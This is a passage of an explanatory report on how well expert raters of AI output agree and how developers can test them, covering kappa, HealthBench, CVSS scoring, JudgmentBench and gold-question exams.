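Kappa is also less precise when the test contains few dangerous answers. Both doctors flagged only five answers in the mostly safe set, so the 95% confidence interval for kappa runs from about 0.05 to 0.58, compared with 0.56 to 0.84 in the balanced set. A developer can narrow the interval by adding dangerous answers to the test, but the resulting kappa will be higher than the same raters would achieve in everyday work, where such answers are scarcer.

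This effect appears in a study by Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, in which ten physicians judged whether AI models had answered 200 exam-style questions correctly. On answers from Gemma 3 4B, a small model that was right only 13.6% of the time, pairs of physicians agreed in 89.1% of cases on average, with a kappa of 0.62. On answers from the larger Gemma 3 27B, they agreed less often (82.9%), but kappa was higher (0.66).

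### Comparing published figures

Several projects that pay experts to judge AI output have reported how well those experts agree. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) reports the widest range of agreement. Eighteen medical experts checked 800 AI answers to medical questions, half of them written with the help of retrieved documents. Two experts independently judged a sample from each task.

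| Study | What the experts judged | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues (GDPval) | Which piece of work is better | Percent agreement, with half credit for some ties | 70.8% |
| Akyürek and colleagues (PRBench) | Whether an answer meets a criterion | Cohen's kappa | 0.589 |
| Akyürek and colleagues (PRBench) | Whether a criterion is itself sound | Approval rate | 93.9% |
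| Kim and colleagues | Whether a cited source matches a retrieved passage | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.926 |
| Kim and colleagues | Whether a passage supports a required point | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.757 |
| Kim and colleagues | Whether an answer covers a required point | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.742 |
| Kim and colleagues | Whether a statement is factually correct | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.512 |
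| Roitblat and colleagues | Whether a document is relevant | Cohen's kappa | 0.238 |

GDPval's 70.8% is almost identical to the 70.3% raw agreement between the document reviewers, but the two figures have different baselines, so this table can't be read as a ranking. GDPval's graders compared a model's work with a human expert's and scored the result 1 if they preferred the model's, 0 if they preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. Two identical scores counted as full agreement, and a tie against a preference counted as half agreement.

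The agreement expected by chance depends on how often graders preferred the human's work. Ignoring ties, if they preferred it half the time, chance agreement would be 50%, and 70.8% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.42. If they preferred it 70% of the time, chance agreement would be 58% and kappa would be about 0.30. Patwardhan and colleagues say they did not use kappa or alpha because their scores are ordered, but weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha both handle ordered scores.

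The two PRBench figures measure different things. The kappa of 0.589 comes from two experts who read answers to 101 tasks and separately marked whether each criterion was met. The 93.9% comes from one expert who read criteria that a colleague had written and judged whether each was accurate, relevant and well constructed. An expert who approved everything without reading it would have produced 100%. Kappa is uninformative here too, because if the author counts as a rater who approves every criterion, observed and chance agreement are both 93.9% and kappa is 0 however careful the second expert was. The approval rate is reassuring about the quality of the rubrics, but it is not evidence that experts would apply them in the same way.

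The differences within Kim and colleagues' study are easier to interpret because the same group used the same statistic throughout. The experts rarely disagreed when matching citations to passages, which is close to clerical work. They disagreed most about whether statements were true, which is the judgment that requires a doctor. The 95% confidence interval for alpha was 0.37 to 0.64 for judging truth and 0.91 to 0.94 for matching citations. The intervals for the two middle tasks overlap almost completely, so the data don't support ranking one above the other.

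Those two middle figures also depend on how the researchers grouped the ratings. The experts could say that a passage or answer supported a required point fully, partially or not at all, but the researchers merged "fully" and "partially" before calculating alpha, so it does not count disagreements about whether support was full or partial.

Kim and colleagues argue that comparisons between models remain reliable despite the low alpha for factual accuracy, because each expert judged every model's answer to a given question. This is partly right, since an expert's strictness affects all the models and largely cancels out. But the design doesn't remove an expert's mistakes about particular statements, or a bias towards one model's style.

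Even within one study, which two groups of reviewers agree more can depend on the statistic. Two years before Roitblat and colleagues' test, 225 attorneys had reviewed the same documents for the government. One of the new teams agreed with the attorneys on 75.6% of documents and with the other new team on 70.3%. But the attorneys had marked only 9.8% of the documents as relevant, which raises the agreement expected by chance to 71%. Kappa, which corrects for chance, is therefore 0.16 between that team and the attorneys, lower than the 0.24 between the two new teams.

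The 95.5% agreement between Wu and colleagues' physicians cannot join the ranking either, since it counts near misses as full agreement.

### "Moderate" and "substantial" agreement

Researchers often translate these numbers into words, usually with a scale from a 1977 article by the statisticians Landis and Koch. The scale describes kappas up to 0.2 as slight agreement, up to 0.4 as fair, up to 0.6 as moderate, up to 0.8 as substantial, and anything higher as almost perfect. *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment*, a study of childcare centres, notes that Landis and Koch themselves called the divisions completely arbitrary.

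On this scale, PRBench's 0.589 is moderate and the German physicians' average of 0.612 is substantial, although the difference is far too small to be meaningful. Other researchers label the same numbers differently. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, a coefficient between 0.61 and 0.80 is moderate, and substantial agreement starts at 0.81. When the same researchers used Cohen's kappa to check how they had sorted participants' comments, they called anything above 0.75 substantial. Kim and colleagues described both 0.742 and 0.926 as "substantial".

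The same ratings can also get a better label if a different statistic is used. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, two clinicians' diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565, which is "moderate" on the Landis and Koch scale, and an AC1 of 0.757, which is "substantial". Geijer and colleagues consider it inappropriate to apply these labels to AC1, but a developer that wanted to advertise its raters would have an incentive to do so.

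A fixed threshold cannot account for how serious a mistake would be. A kappa of 0.6 may be fine for choosing the clearer of two emails but worrying for deciding whether a drug dose could kill someone. James describes a proposal to replace universal cut-offs with a comparison against what a fresh group of raters achieves on the same task. That would show whether raters perform as well as others, but the developer would still have to decide whether that is good enough. For a safety test, the developer should state in advance how many dangerous answers it will accept raters disagreeing about.

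### Repeat ratings by the same person

Raters can also disagree with themselves. Researchers measure a rater's consistency, called intra-rater reliability, by giving the rater the same case again after enough time to forget it. They use the same statistics as for agreement between raters, but compare the rater's new judgments with their earlier ones instead of a colleague's.

The CVSS researchers retested 59 of their participants after nine months. Each person scored two flaws they had seen before, mixed with two new ones so that the repeats were harder to recognise. Depending on the flaw, 34% to 56% of them gave a different severity level the second time.

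This is a lot of inconsistency from people who use the scale at work, but the test was hard. The researchers deliberately chose two flaws that had already divided participants. The other two were weaknesses that some participants did not consider flaws. The changes went in both directions, with 24 scores falling to a lower severity level and 27 rising to a higher one, which looks more like indecision than a general shift in standards over the nine months.

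Repeat ratings are useful because low agreement between two people may mean that neither is consistent. They are also easy to collect, since the developer only has to add a few cases the rater has already rated to their normal work. But they test only reliability, not validity.

### Averaging several raters

If individual raters are inconsistent, the standard remedy is to average the scores of several. Their random errors partly cancel, and the Spearman-Brown formula of 1910 predicts how much more reliable the average will be:

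R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here r is the reliability of a single rater (usually an intraclass correlation), k is the number of raters, and R is the reliability of their average score. If a single rater has a reliability of 0.5, the average score of three raters has a reliability of 1.5 / 2, or 0.75.

| Reliability of one rater | Average of three | Average of five | Raters needed to reach 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
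| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 9 |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 4 |

Each additional rater raises reliability less than the one before. Raising the reliability of a single rater from 0.3 to 0.5 cuts the panel needed from 21 people to nine (last column), so it can be worth paying more for better raters or spending time on a clearer rubric.

Published reliability figures can be misleading if it is unclear whether they refer to one rater or to an average of several. A panel of five could report a reliability of 0.83 even though each member's was only 0.5. The higher figure applies to the panel's average scores, but a developer deciding whether to trust any one member to work alone needs the lower one. Geijer and colleagues suggest reporting both when they differ widely.

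### Agreement on the wrong answer

The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that raters make independent errors. If they share a misconception, they will agree with one another and still be wrong.

The CVSS study shows how raters can agree on a wrong answer. One part of the scale, called availability, measures whether a flaw stops a service from working. The official guide says that it does not cover whether the data remain available. When asked about this, 112 of the 196 professionals wrongly included the data, and 74 answered correctly. Two participants chosen at random would both give that wrong answer about 33% of the time and both give the right one about 14% of the time, so more than two thirds of their agreement would be on the wrong answer.

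If panels came from a large profession with the same split of opinion, adding raters would make the majority more likely to choose the wrong reading, from about 61% of the time with three raters to about 93% with 101.

Raters may also share an error because they see the same source. The ten German physicians worked independently, but each saw the reference answer from a set of medical students' flashcards. They were free to reject it, but if a flashcard was wrong and the physicians trusted it, the mistake would have raised their agreement.

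## Does disagreement come from the rater, the case or the question asked?

A developer can't tell from a low kappa what needs fixing. Two doctors may disagree because one is stricter, because the case leaves out something they need to know, or because they read the criterion differently. Replacing one of them would not fix a vague criterion.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein distinguish the ways professional judgments vary. Suppose three doctors score the same answers out of ten, and one of them scores them again a month later.

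| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor | 8 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Second doctor | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Third doctor | 6 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| First doctor, a month later | 7 | 7 | 4 | 6 |

The second doctor scores every answer two points lower than the first does. This steady difference in severity is level noise, and adding two points to each of the second doctor's scores removes it. The third doctor is as generous as the first on average but prefers B to A. This is pattern noise, which adjusting the averages cannot remove. The first doctor's change of mind over the month is occasion noise.

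Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, measures these effects in real ratings. It treats each judgment as a sum:

judgment = overall average + case + rater + criterion + remainder

The researcher estimates the variance of each part and expresses it as a share of the total. The rater's part is level noise. The remainder contains both pattern noise and occasion noise, which the researcher can separate only if the same person rates the same case more than once.

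### Case specificity

Experts perform unevenly from case to case, which is one reason to expect a large remainder. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, trace this finding to Elstein and colleagues, who reported in 1978 that a physician's performance on one case did not predict performance on the next. Researchers call this case specificity. Norman and colleagues later studied 6,342 medical students and found that about 80% of the error variance came from individual test items.

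Case specificity makes short tests of raters unreliable. If the correlation between raters' performance on any two cases is 0.1, a ten-case test has a reliability of only 0.53 by the Spearman-Brown formula, which applies to cases as well as raters. Reaching 0.8 would take 36 cases.

### Physicians in HealthBench

HealthBench is OpenAI's benchmark for medical AI. In the part that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed, 186 physicians made 60,896 judgments about whether a model's answer met a stated criterion. Each of the 29,511 cases combined a conversation, an answer and one of 34 criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

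| Source of variation in the judgments | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

Physicians differed little in severity, with a standard deviation in pass rates of about 6.6 percentage points after allowing for the criteria. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven physicians whose grading stood out, the disagreement rate fell by 0.06 percentage points. Eliminating all differences in severity would lower it by only about 0.9 points (twice the physician variance).

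Borgohain and Mariathas treat the remainder as pattern and occasion noise and consider it strikingly consistent with Norman's 80%. This overstates the noise, because their model has no separate term for the case. The remainder therefore also includes real differences between good and bad answers, on which physicians may agree completely.

A rough calculation can separate the two. Physicians who graded the same case disagreed about 22% of the time. For yes-or-no judgments, the variance within a case is half the disagreement rate, or 0.11, which is 61% of the total. Subtracting the 2.4% due to differences in the physicians' severity leaves about 58% for pattern and occasion noise. The rest of the remainder, about 23% of the total, reflects the physicians' shared judgments of how the answers differed. This noise is still more than 20 times as large as the differences in severity, but the resemblance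 to Norman's figure is probably a coincidence.

The most useful finding concerns missing information. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled whether some of the conversations contained avoidable uncertainty, such as missing context or ambiguous phrasing, or only genuine medical uncertainty. A question about a child's fever that doesn't give the child's age, for example, lacks context.

| Type of conversation | Cases | Disagreement |
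|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Some avoidable uncertainty | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Avoidable uncertainty multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55 (95% CI 2.13 to 3.06). Genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect, perhaps because physicians easily agree that an answer should admit when medicine has no settled view.

If supplying the missing details brought the third group down to the level of the first, disagreement across all these cases would fall by nearly a third, from 19% to 13%. The effect is therefore larger than it sounds when Borgohain and Mariathas stress that these labels explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement.

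But supplying the details might not achieve that. When a conversation lacks context, graders often have to judge whether the model should have asked for more, which may itself be hard. Criteria about seeking context had the highest disagreement rate of any group, at 30.0%. The published comparison doesn't separate the effect of the missing information from the effect of these criteria.

Most cases (94.1%) had exactly two physician graders, so most disagreements were one against one, with no majority to suggest who was wrong. No physician graded the same case twice, so the size of occasion noise is unknown, but it could be large. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study by Jackson and colleagues in which pathologists repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time on biopsies with atypia, a borderline abnormality.

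Physicians did not agree more when they graded within their own specialty, but this is weak evidence against matching experts to cases. The researchers had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases they had graded, and on average only 42% of those cases were in the inferred specialty. OpenAI had also selected the physicians beforehand, so the 2.4% does not measure how much an unscreened group would differ.

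### Security professionals and CVSS

The wording of the question has a clearer effect on disagreement in software security. A CVSS severity score combines the answers to eight questions about a flaw. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* had each of 196 professionals answer them for four flaws.

One question, called scope, is whether a flaw can affect resources outside the vulnerable component's own security limits. For each of five flaws of different kinds, about 60% of participants chose "unchanged" and 40% chose "changed", and the agreement coefficient never rose above 0.08. One participant compared asking ten people about scope to getting "10 coin tosses".

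Participants also judged whether an attack needs a user to do something. They assessed two cross-site scripting flaws, which let an attacker run code in a visitor's browser. In one, the victim had to click on a malicious link, and 76% of participants said that the attack required user interaction. In the other, the code was already stored on a page that the victim would visit, and only 58% said so. The official written examples count visiting the page as interaction, but many of the professionals didn't know this.

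Version 4 of CVSS, released in 2023, dropped the scope question and divided user interaction into active and passive. The participants answered the version 3.1 questions, so the study can't show whether these changes helped.

In the study of 196 professionals, all the raters' personal factors together explained about 12% of the variation in performance. Those who consulted the CVSS documents during their usual assessments scored about 0.4 standard deviations higher for correctness, and those who knew how the documents treat difficult cases also did better. Years of using CVSS had no detectable effect, although an earlier study by Allodi and colleagues found that experience improved accuracy.

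About 30% of participants had never read the documents, and the guidance on one difficult question was spread across several documents. The researchers suggested putting better guidance in the online calculator, which 77% of participants already used. This seems more practical than dismissing the people who hadn't read the documents.

The follow-up nine months later gives the best evidence on occasion noise. The 59 participants each rescored two flaws they had rated before, and they changed the severity level in 51 of 118 ratings (43%). At least one rating changed for 68% of participants, which is about the share expected if each rating had an independent 43% chance of changing. This is a crude test, with only two repeats per person, but it gives no sign that a few erratic people caused the inconsistency.

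Organisations also score software flaws inconsistently. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compared CVSS scores in the US National Vulnerability Database with those from the companies and other bodies that register flaws. For 194 of 266 organisations, a typical entry differed from the database on at least one of the eight questions. Some organisations also gave different scores to flaws they had described in identical words.

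When Zhang and colleagues asked the scorers why their scores differed, some explanations pointed to human error, while others suggested that different scores were correct. Two flaws with the same vague description can differ in how dangerous they are, so anyone who sees only the description is missing context, much like a HealthBench physician who doesn't know a patient's age. A model trained on one organisation's scores may also learn that organisation's tolerance for risk. When the researchers tested such models on scores from another source, accuracy could fall by 40%.

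Some apparent disagreement comes from asking different questions. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared several systems for prioritising vulnerabilities, CVSS and EPSS both among them, and found kappas between −0.01 and 0.01. CVSS measures how severe a flaw is, while EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit it. A severe flaw that attackers are unlikely to exploit should therefore score high on CVSS and low on EPSS. If a developer asks experts how "important" a flaw is, some may rate its severity and others the likelihood that it will be exploited.

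### Experts checking AI security work

Experts who judge AI output have disagreed for both kinds of reason. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), two software engineers with seven and eight years' experience labelled 50 pieces of AI-written code as secure or not secure. They agreed on 33, with a kappa of 0.36. One called 30 pieces secure and the other 17, so they had to disagree on at least 13.

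This disagreement is mostly level noise, so the rater does matter here. But replacing one of the engineers would have been premature because nobody had established which of them was right. An automated judge agreed with one on nine of the disputed pieces and with the other on eight. The developer first needed to decide how much risk was acceptable in a piece rated "secure".

A narrower question can avoid that problem. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, the two doctoral students agreed on all 50 findings, but they only had to decide whether each finding matched the evidence for a known vulnerability. They were different people judging different material, so the comparison is only suggestive. Raters answering the narrow question also cannot credit a model for finding a real flaw that nobody knew about.

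Raters can disagree even when they use a rubric. In *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (2025), two researchers graded AI answers with rubrics and reached kappas of only 0.41 and 0.42.

Agreement between the same raters can vary widely by criterion. In *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026), which tests how well models understand web attacks, experts' pairwise kappas before standardisation were 0.71 to 0.80 for sensitivity, 0.14 to 0.24 for accuracy, and −0.02 to 0.29 for completeness. The experts agreed consistently on sensitivity, so it would have been a mistake to dismiss them because their agreement on the other two criteria was sometimes close to chance.

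After standardisation, kappas for the three qualities rose to between 0.88 and 0.99. Agreement on the total score was lower in a separate validation set, with intraclass correlations of 0.72 and 0.74. These are different statistics, but the validation result is a safer guide to how well experts would agree on new material.

Security experts also complain about missing context. For *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026) interviewed 15 people who write or use reports on security alerts. Several said they often couldn't tell a real attack from a false alarm without knowing what the affected machine was for. The researchers turned the interviews into a checklist, and two experienced raters applied it to ten real reports. The raters agreed on just over 60% of the items, even though experts had already reviewed the wording twice.

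### Lawyers comparing and scoring drafts

The best test of the question's effect would give the same experts the same work and change only the question. Yang and colleagues came close with JudgmentBench. Their 51 lawyers worked through up to 30 legal tasks, alternating between choosing the better of two drafts and scoring drafts against a rubric. They made 1,530 choices and gave 1,539 scores. The researchers had created drafts at three levels of quality by telling an AI model to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" on six qualities, including precision and depth of analysis.

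The rank correlations of 0.91 for choices and 0.15 for rubric scores exaggerate how much the two methods differed on individual judgments. Lawyers choosing between two drafts picked the supposedly better one 66.9% of the time, while it scored higher on the rubric 54.2% of the time (counting ties as half).

The gap widens because the correlations pool the judgments of many lawyers. Each pairing received about 17 choices. A majority of 17 independent judgments would be right 93% of the time if each had a 66.9% chance of being right, but only 64% of the time if each had a 54.2% chance. A modest improvement in the question can therefore help a developer with a large panel much more than a developer who pays for one opinion per answer.

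The rubrics seem to have failed because most of their criteria didn't separate better drafts from worse ones. When drafts from different quality levels were compared on a single criterion, they earned the same points about three quarters of the time. The choices' better result, 66.9%, didn't depend on any one lawyer. Removing any one of them left it between 66.1% and 67.5%.

However, the way the researchers constructed the drafts probably favoured comparison. The draft that was meant to be better was also longer in 99.3% of pairs, so someone who always chose the longer draft would have matched the intended order almost perfectly. The lawyers scored 66.9%, so they clearly didn't judge by length alone.

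In a follow-up, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to repeat 300 comparisons with the weaker drafts lengthened. The excellent draft's share of the choices fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If length helped the excellent draft in the first round exactly as much as it hurt it in the second, its share with drafts of equal length would be the average, 57.0%, with a confidence interval of about 51% to 63%.

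That is not much better than the 54.2% for rubrics in the main study. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the repeated pairs were a subset and the rubric scores may have benefited from length too. The follow-up didn't include rubric scoring. The longer versions of the weaker drafts may also have actually been better, because they had room for more analysis.

The test drafts also favoured comparison because their six qualities rose or fell together, so a lawyer could find the better draft from a general impression. Real drafts are often precise but incomplete, or thorough but badly reasoned. When the researchers made drafts with mixed strengths, comparison still did better, but an AI model judged them instead of a lawyer.

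The seven most experienced lawyers, with at least 20 years in practice, chose the supposedly better draft only 55.7% of the time, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years, which raises further doubt about the intended order. They may have been worse judges or less impressed by long memos. The data can't show which, because the only reference standard is the instructions given to the model.

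JudgmentBench therefore shows that these rubrics were poor at detecting the differences its designers had built in. It is weaker evidence that comparison measures legal quality better.

### When to fix the task

When qualified people disagree on the same question, fixing the task helps more than replacing raters. If 60% of a profession reads a question one way and 40% the other, new recruits from that profession will probably split the same way. Clarifying the question improves every later rating, whereas replacing one of 186 physicians changes about half a percent of ratings. The HealthBench figures support this, since supplying missing context could add six percentage points and removing every difference in rater severity could add less than one.

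A developer can find the source of disagreement by giving several raters the same cases and repeating a few of them later. If disagreement is concentrated in one criterion, that criterion needs revising. If raters often reverse their own judgments, the developer should check whether they lacked information or time before blaming them. If one rater is consistently stricter than the rest, agreeing on a threshold is cheaper than hiring a replacement.

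Replacing a rater makes sense when the rater is careless or doesn't know the subject, but an analysis of variance can easily miss such a person. In HealthBench, the physician's share of the variance measures only how strict each physician is. A physician who ignored the answers and passed 77% of them at random (the average pass rate) would look normal by that measure, and the errors would add to the unexplained variance. But that physician would disagree with a typical colleague about 35% of the time, compared with the usual 22%. A developer should therefore track how often each rater disagrees with others on shared cases, although a high rate could also come from an expert who noticed what the others missed.

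## How can raters be tested on cases with known answers?

When a rater often disagrees with colleagues, a developer can test whether the rater is right by using gold questions, which are cases whose answers the developer already knows.

Gold questions can also expose mistakes that raters share. In *How Do You Grade the Graders?*, Khan describes how the health technology company Qure.ai checks three people who transcribe, translate and summarise calls to a health hotline in Mozambique. If all three misheard "measles" as "malaria", comparing their work with a doctor's transcript would reveal the error, as long as the doctor heard the word correctly.

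### Choosing cases and establishing the answers

Gold questions should resemble the real work, so a random sample of past cases is a good start. But few of those cases will be dangerous, so the developer will usually have to add some that are.

Some reference answers don't depend on opinion. A security flaw is real if a specialist can reproduce it, and a legal citation is false if the case doesn't exist. A developer can also create a known error by changing a drug dose in a sound answer, much as the *BMJ* planted errors in manuscripts. But a planted error may be easier to spot than a natural one, and the answer may also contain mistakes that nobody planted.

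Other answers need expert judgment. The experts should write down their own answers before they see a proposed one, which could sway them. At Qure.ai, a call can serve as a gold question once trusted people, such as doctors and the most senior annotator, have done all three parts of the work on it, so the supply of gold questions grows as they work.

The developer must also decide what counts as a match. Two good translations may share hardly any words, so Qure.ai uses an AI model to compare their meaning, while it scores transcripts by the share of correct characters. When raters label answers safe or unsafe, a correct label alone is weak evidence of skill, since a guess is right half the time on a balanced test. Asking the rater to point to the error makes guessing much harder.

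### The entry exam

An entry exam tests raters before they do any real work. The data-labelling company Toloka separates this exam from the training that precedes it, according to its *Screen annotators with Exams for higher-quality data*. Clients choose how many tasks an expert must complete and how many must be acceptable. They can grade by exact match, ask an AI agent whether a submission is close enough to the reference answer, or apply the quality criteria they use for real work. If they use the AI agent, its judgments need testing too.

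In *SIQA*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 17 annotators for a project on the quality of scientific images, such as molecular structures and geometric diagrams. The annotators were professionals and students in scientific fields. Each scored 30 images, and only annotators whose scores had a rank correlation above 0.8 with the consensus of senior annotators could continue.

This threshold is demanding, but a rank correlation ignores how harshly an annotator scores, so someone who scored every image one point too low would still get a perfect 1. With only thirty images, an observed correlation of 0.8 also has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.62 to 0.90, so one of two equally good annotators could easily pass while the other fails.

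### Setting the pass mark

Many thresholds have no formal basis. Qure.ai requires 85% for transcription and 90% for translation and fact extraction, figures Khan calls "educated guesses".

Examiners often use a more deliberate procedure, the Angoff method. For each question, several judges each estimate what share of candidates who only just deserve to pass would answer correctly. Under University of Edinburgh guidance (2024), judges discuss any question on which their estimates differ by more than 0.2, then estimate again independently. As Ricker explains in a review of the method, the sum of a judge's estimates is that judge's pass mark, and the average across judges is the pass mark for the test.

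Suppose three doctors set the pass mark for a five-question exam on spotting unsafe medical advice. At first, one estimates that 30% of borderline raters would notice a missing referral and another estimates 65%, so the three discuss the difference. The table shows their estimates after the discussion.

| What is wrong with the answer | First doctor | Second doctor | Third doctor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
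| Tenfold overdose | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Dangerous drug interaction | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Nothing | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Missing urgent referral | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Invented guideline | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Total | 3.70 | 4.00 | 3.70 | 3.80 |

The pass mark is 3.8 out of 5, or 76%. On a 20-question exam with the same mix, it would be 15.2, which the developer would round up to 16.

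In *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, Zieky and Perie suggest using 10 to 15 judges to set the pass mark and stress that no true pass mark exists for them to discover. They recommend checking the judges' estimates against real results, because it is hard to imagine how a borderline candidate would answer. Judges who can see the correct answers may also think the questions are easier than they are and set the mark too high. A developer could check its pass mark by giving the exam to raters whose work it already trusts.

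A more serious limitation for safety work is that the method doesn't establish whether patients can safely rely on someone who passes. It produces the score that judges expect from a barely competent colleague, and the three doctors expect that colleague to overlook four in ten missing referrals. Zieky and Perie advise deciding whether it is worse to pass someone who deserves to fail or to fail someone who deserves to pass, then adjusting the passing mark to make the worse mistake less likely. Passing the wrong person is clearly worse in their example of licensing airline pilots, and also when certifying people who check medical advice for lethal errors, so the Angoff figure is better treated as a minimum.

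### How many questions an exam needs

Even with the right pass mark, luck affects who passes. If a rater has the same chance p of getting each of n questions right, and the questions are independent, the chance of getting at least c right is:

P(pass) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = c to k = n

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions from n. The table applies the formula to exams with a pass mark of 85%.

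| Pass mark | Rater who is 90% accurate | Rater who is 85% accurate | Rater who is 75% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 out of 20 | 87% pass | 65% pass | 23% pass |
| 51 out of 60 | 93% pass | 59% pass | 5% pass |
| 85 out of 100 | 96% pass | 57% pass | 1% pass |

Suppose half the applicants are 90% accurate and the other half are 75% accurate. About one in five of those who pass the 20-question exam will be from the weaker half, compared with about one in 20 for the 60-question exam. But a longer exam does little to make the result more predictable for someone whose accuracy is exactly at the pass mark.

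Retakes undo much of the benefit of an exam. A 75% accurate rater who gets three attempts at the 20-question version, with new questions each time, has a 53% chance of passing at least once. If a developer allows retakes, it should require more training first or combine the scores from all attempts.

Long exams are also expensive. GDPval's graders took more than an hour per comparison, so 60 questions would take them about a week and a half of full-time work. For tasks this slow, a developer may have to accept a short entry exam and gather the rest of the evidence from gold questions hidden in paid work.

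### Testing for dangerous mistakes

A rater can pass a test of overall accuracy while missing every unsafe answer. If only two of 20 answers are unsafe, someone who approves everything scores 18. Scoring safe and unsafe answers separately reveals the problem. Sensitivity is the share of unsafe answers that the rater flags, and specificity is the share of safe answers that the rater approves. This rater has a sensitivity of zero and a specificity of 100%.

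A developer should therefore set a separate pass mark for each part of the exam. Zieky and Perie make a similar point about language exams, where reading English well should not compensate for being unable to speak it. The drawback is that each part has fewer questions than the whole exam, so its score is less reliable.

A perfect score on the dangerous cases is also weaker evidence than it looks. A rater who misses a share m of dangerous answers has a (1 − m)³⁰ chance of catching all 30 in a test. That chance is about 4% for a rater who misses 10% and 21% for one who misses 5%. By the usual 95% standard, a perfect score on 30 cases therefore rules out only miss rates above about 10%. Ruling out a miss rate above 5% takes 59 cases without a mistake, and ruling out one above 1% takes 299.

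However, if raters must catch all 30 dangerous answers to pass, a rater who misses only 2% of such answers would still have a 45% chance of failing. A developer could allow one or two misses on a longer test, or test the rater again on new cases after a single miss.

These calculations also apply only to dangers like those in the test. Because of case specificity, a doctor who catches 30 overdoses may still overlook a missing referral. The test needs many varied cases, but for a given number of cases, more variety means fewer of each type. If the 30 cases consist of ten overdoses, ten missing referrals and ten drug interactions, a perfect score is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 26% for any one type.

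Evaluators can also combine sensitivity and specificity by weighting each mistake by its harm. Suppose two raters each check 1,000 answers, 50 of which are unsafe.

| | First rater | Second rater |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 80% |
| Specificity | 85% | 97% |
| Overall accuracy | 85.5% | 96.2% |
| Unsafe answers missed, on average | 2.5 | 10 |
| Safe answers flagged, on average | 142.5 | 28.5 |
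| Total harm if a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm | 167.5 | 128.5 |
| Total harm if a miss is 20 times as bad | 192.5 | 228.5 |

The second rater is far more accurate overall, but the first is the better choice if a miss is more than about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. The developer should decide how much weight to give each kind of error before seeing the scores, so that it can't choose the weights to suit a favoured rater.

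Raters' overall scores also depend on the mix of cases. On an exam with equal numbers of safe and unsafe answers, the first rater would score 90% and the second 88.5%, reversing their ranking. An exam with many dangerous cases is useful for measuring sensitivity, but its overall score does not predict accuracy in everyday work.

### Hiding gold questions in the work

Raters may be more careful during an entry exam than they are later because they know the exam counts. Hidden gold questions measure how raters normally work.

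Qure.ai gives each annotator batches of 30 recordings. Each batch includes three gold questions, which look like the rest but have trusted answers. The annotator completes the batch without seeing those answers, and the system then scores the gold questions against them. An annotator can complete up to two batches a day, so collecting 60 gold scores takes at least ten working days.

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, describe a similar check on people who score general chatbot answers from 0 to 10. About 10% of the items are controls, either gold questions or attention checks. An attention check might contain an instruction to enter a particular score, or include an answer that is obvious nonsense. These checks identify raters who aren't reading, but they don't measure expertise. For gold questions, a score within one point of the reference counts as correct.

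Zou and colleagues' protocol excludes raters who fail more than two attention checks or miss more than 20% of the gold questions. They give these figures as examples, and their raters don't work in a high-stakes field, but the effect of the gold-question rule depends heavily on when the developer applies it. If gold questions make up 5% of the work, a rater will have seen about five after 100 answers. A rater who is right on 90% of gold questions then has an 8% chance of being excluded, and one who is right on only 70% has a 47% chance. After 1,000 answers and 50 gold questions, the chances are about 1% and 92%.

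A developer should wait until a rater has answered enough gold questions before excluding them, unless a single mistake is alarming. In the meantime, it can have a second person check the work of raters who have started badly.

Failing cases with known answers also casts doubt on the rater's earlier work. Zou and colleagues discard the affected ratings and give the cases to someone else. This is sensible when the rater was careless throughout, but it wastes good ratings when the problem is limited to one topic. A doctor who fails only the questions on children's medicine could keep rating advice for adults, while someone else reviews the doctor's earlier ratings of advice about children.

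Raters also deserve protection from failures that aren't theirs. Qure.ai records work as impossible to grade, instead of giving it a zero, when its scoring software is unavailable. It also records which thresholds applied when it issued each score, so raising a threshold later doesn't turn an old pass into a failure.

### When the answer key is wrong

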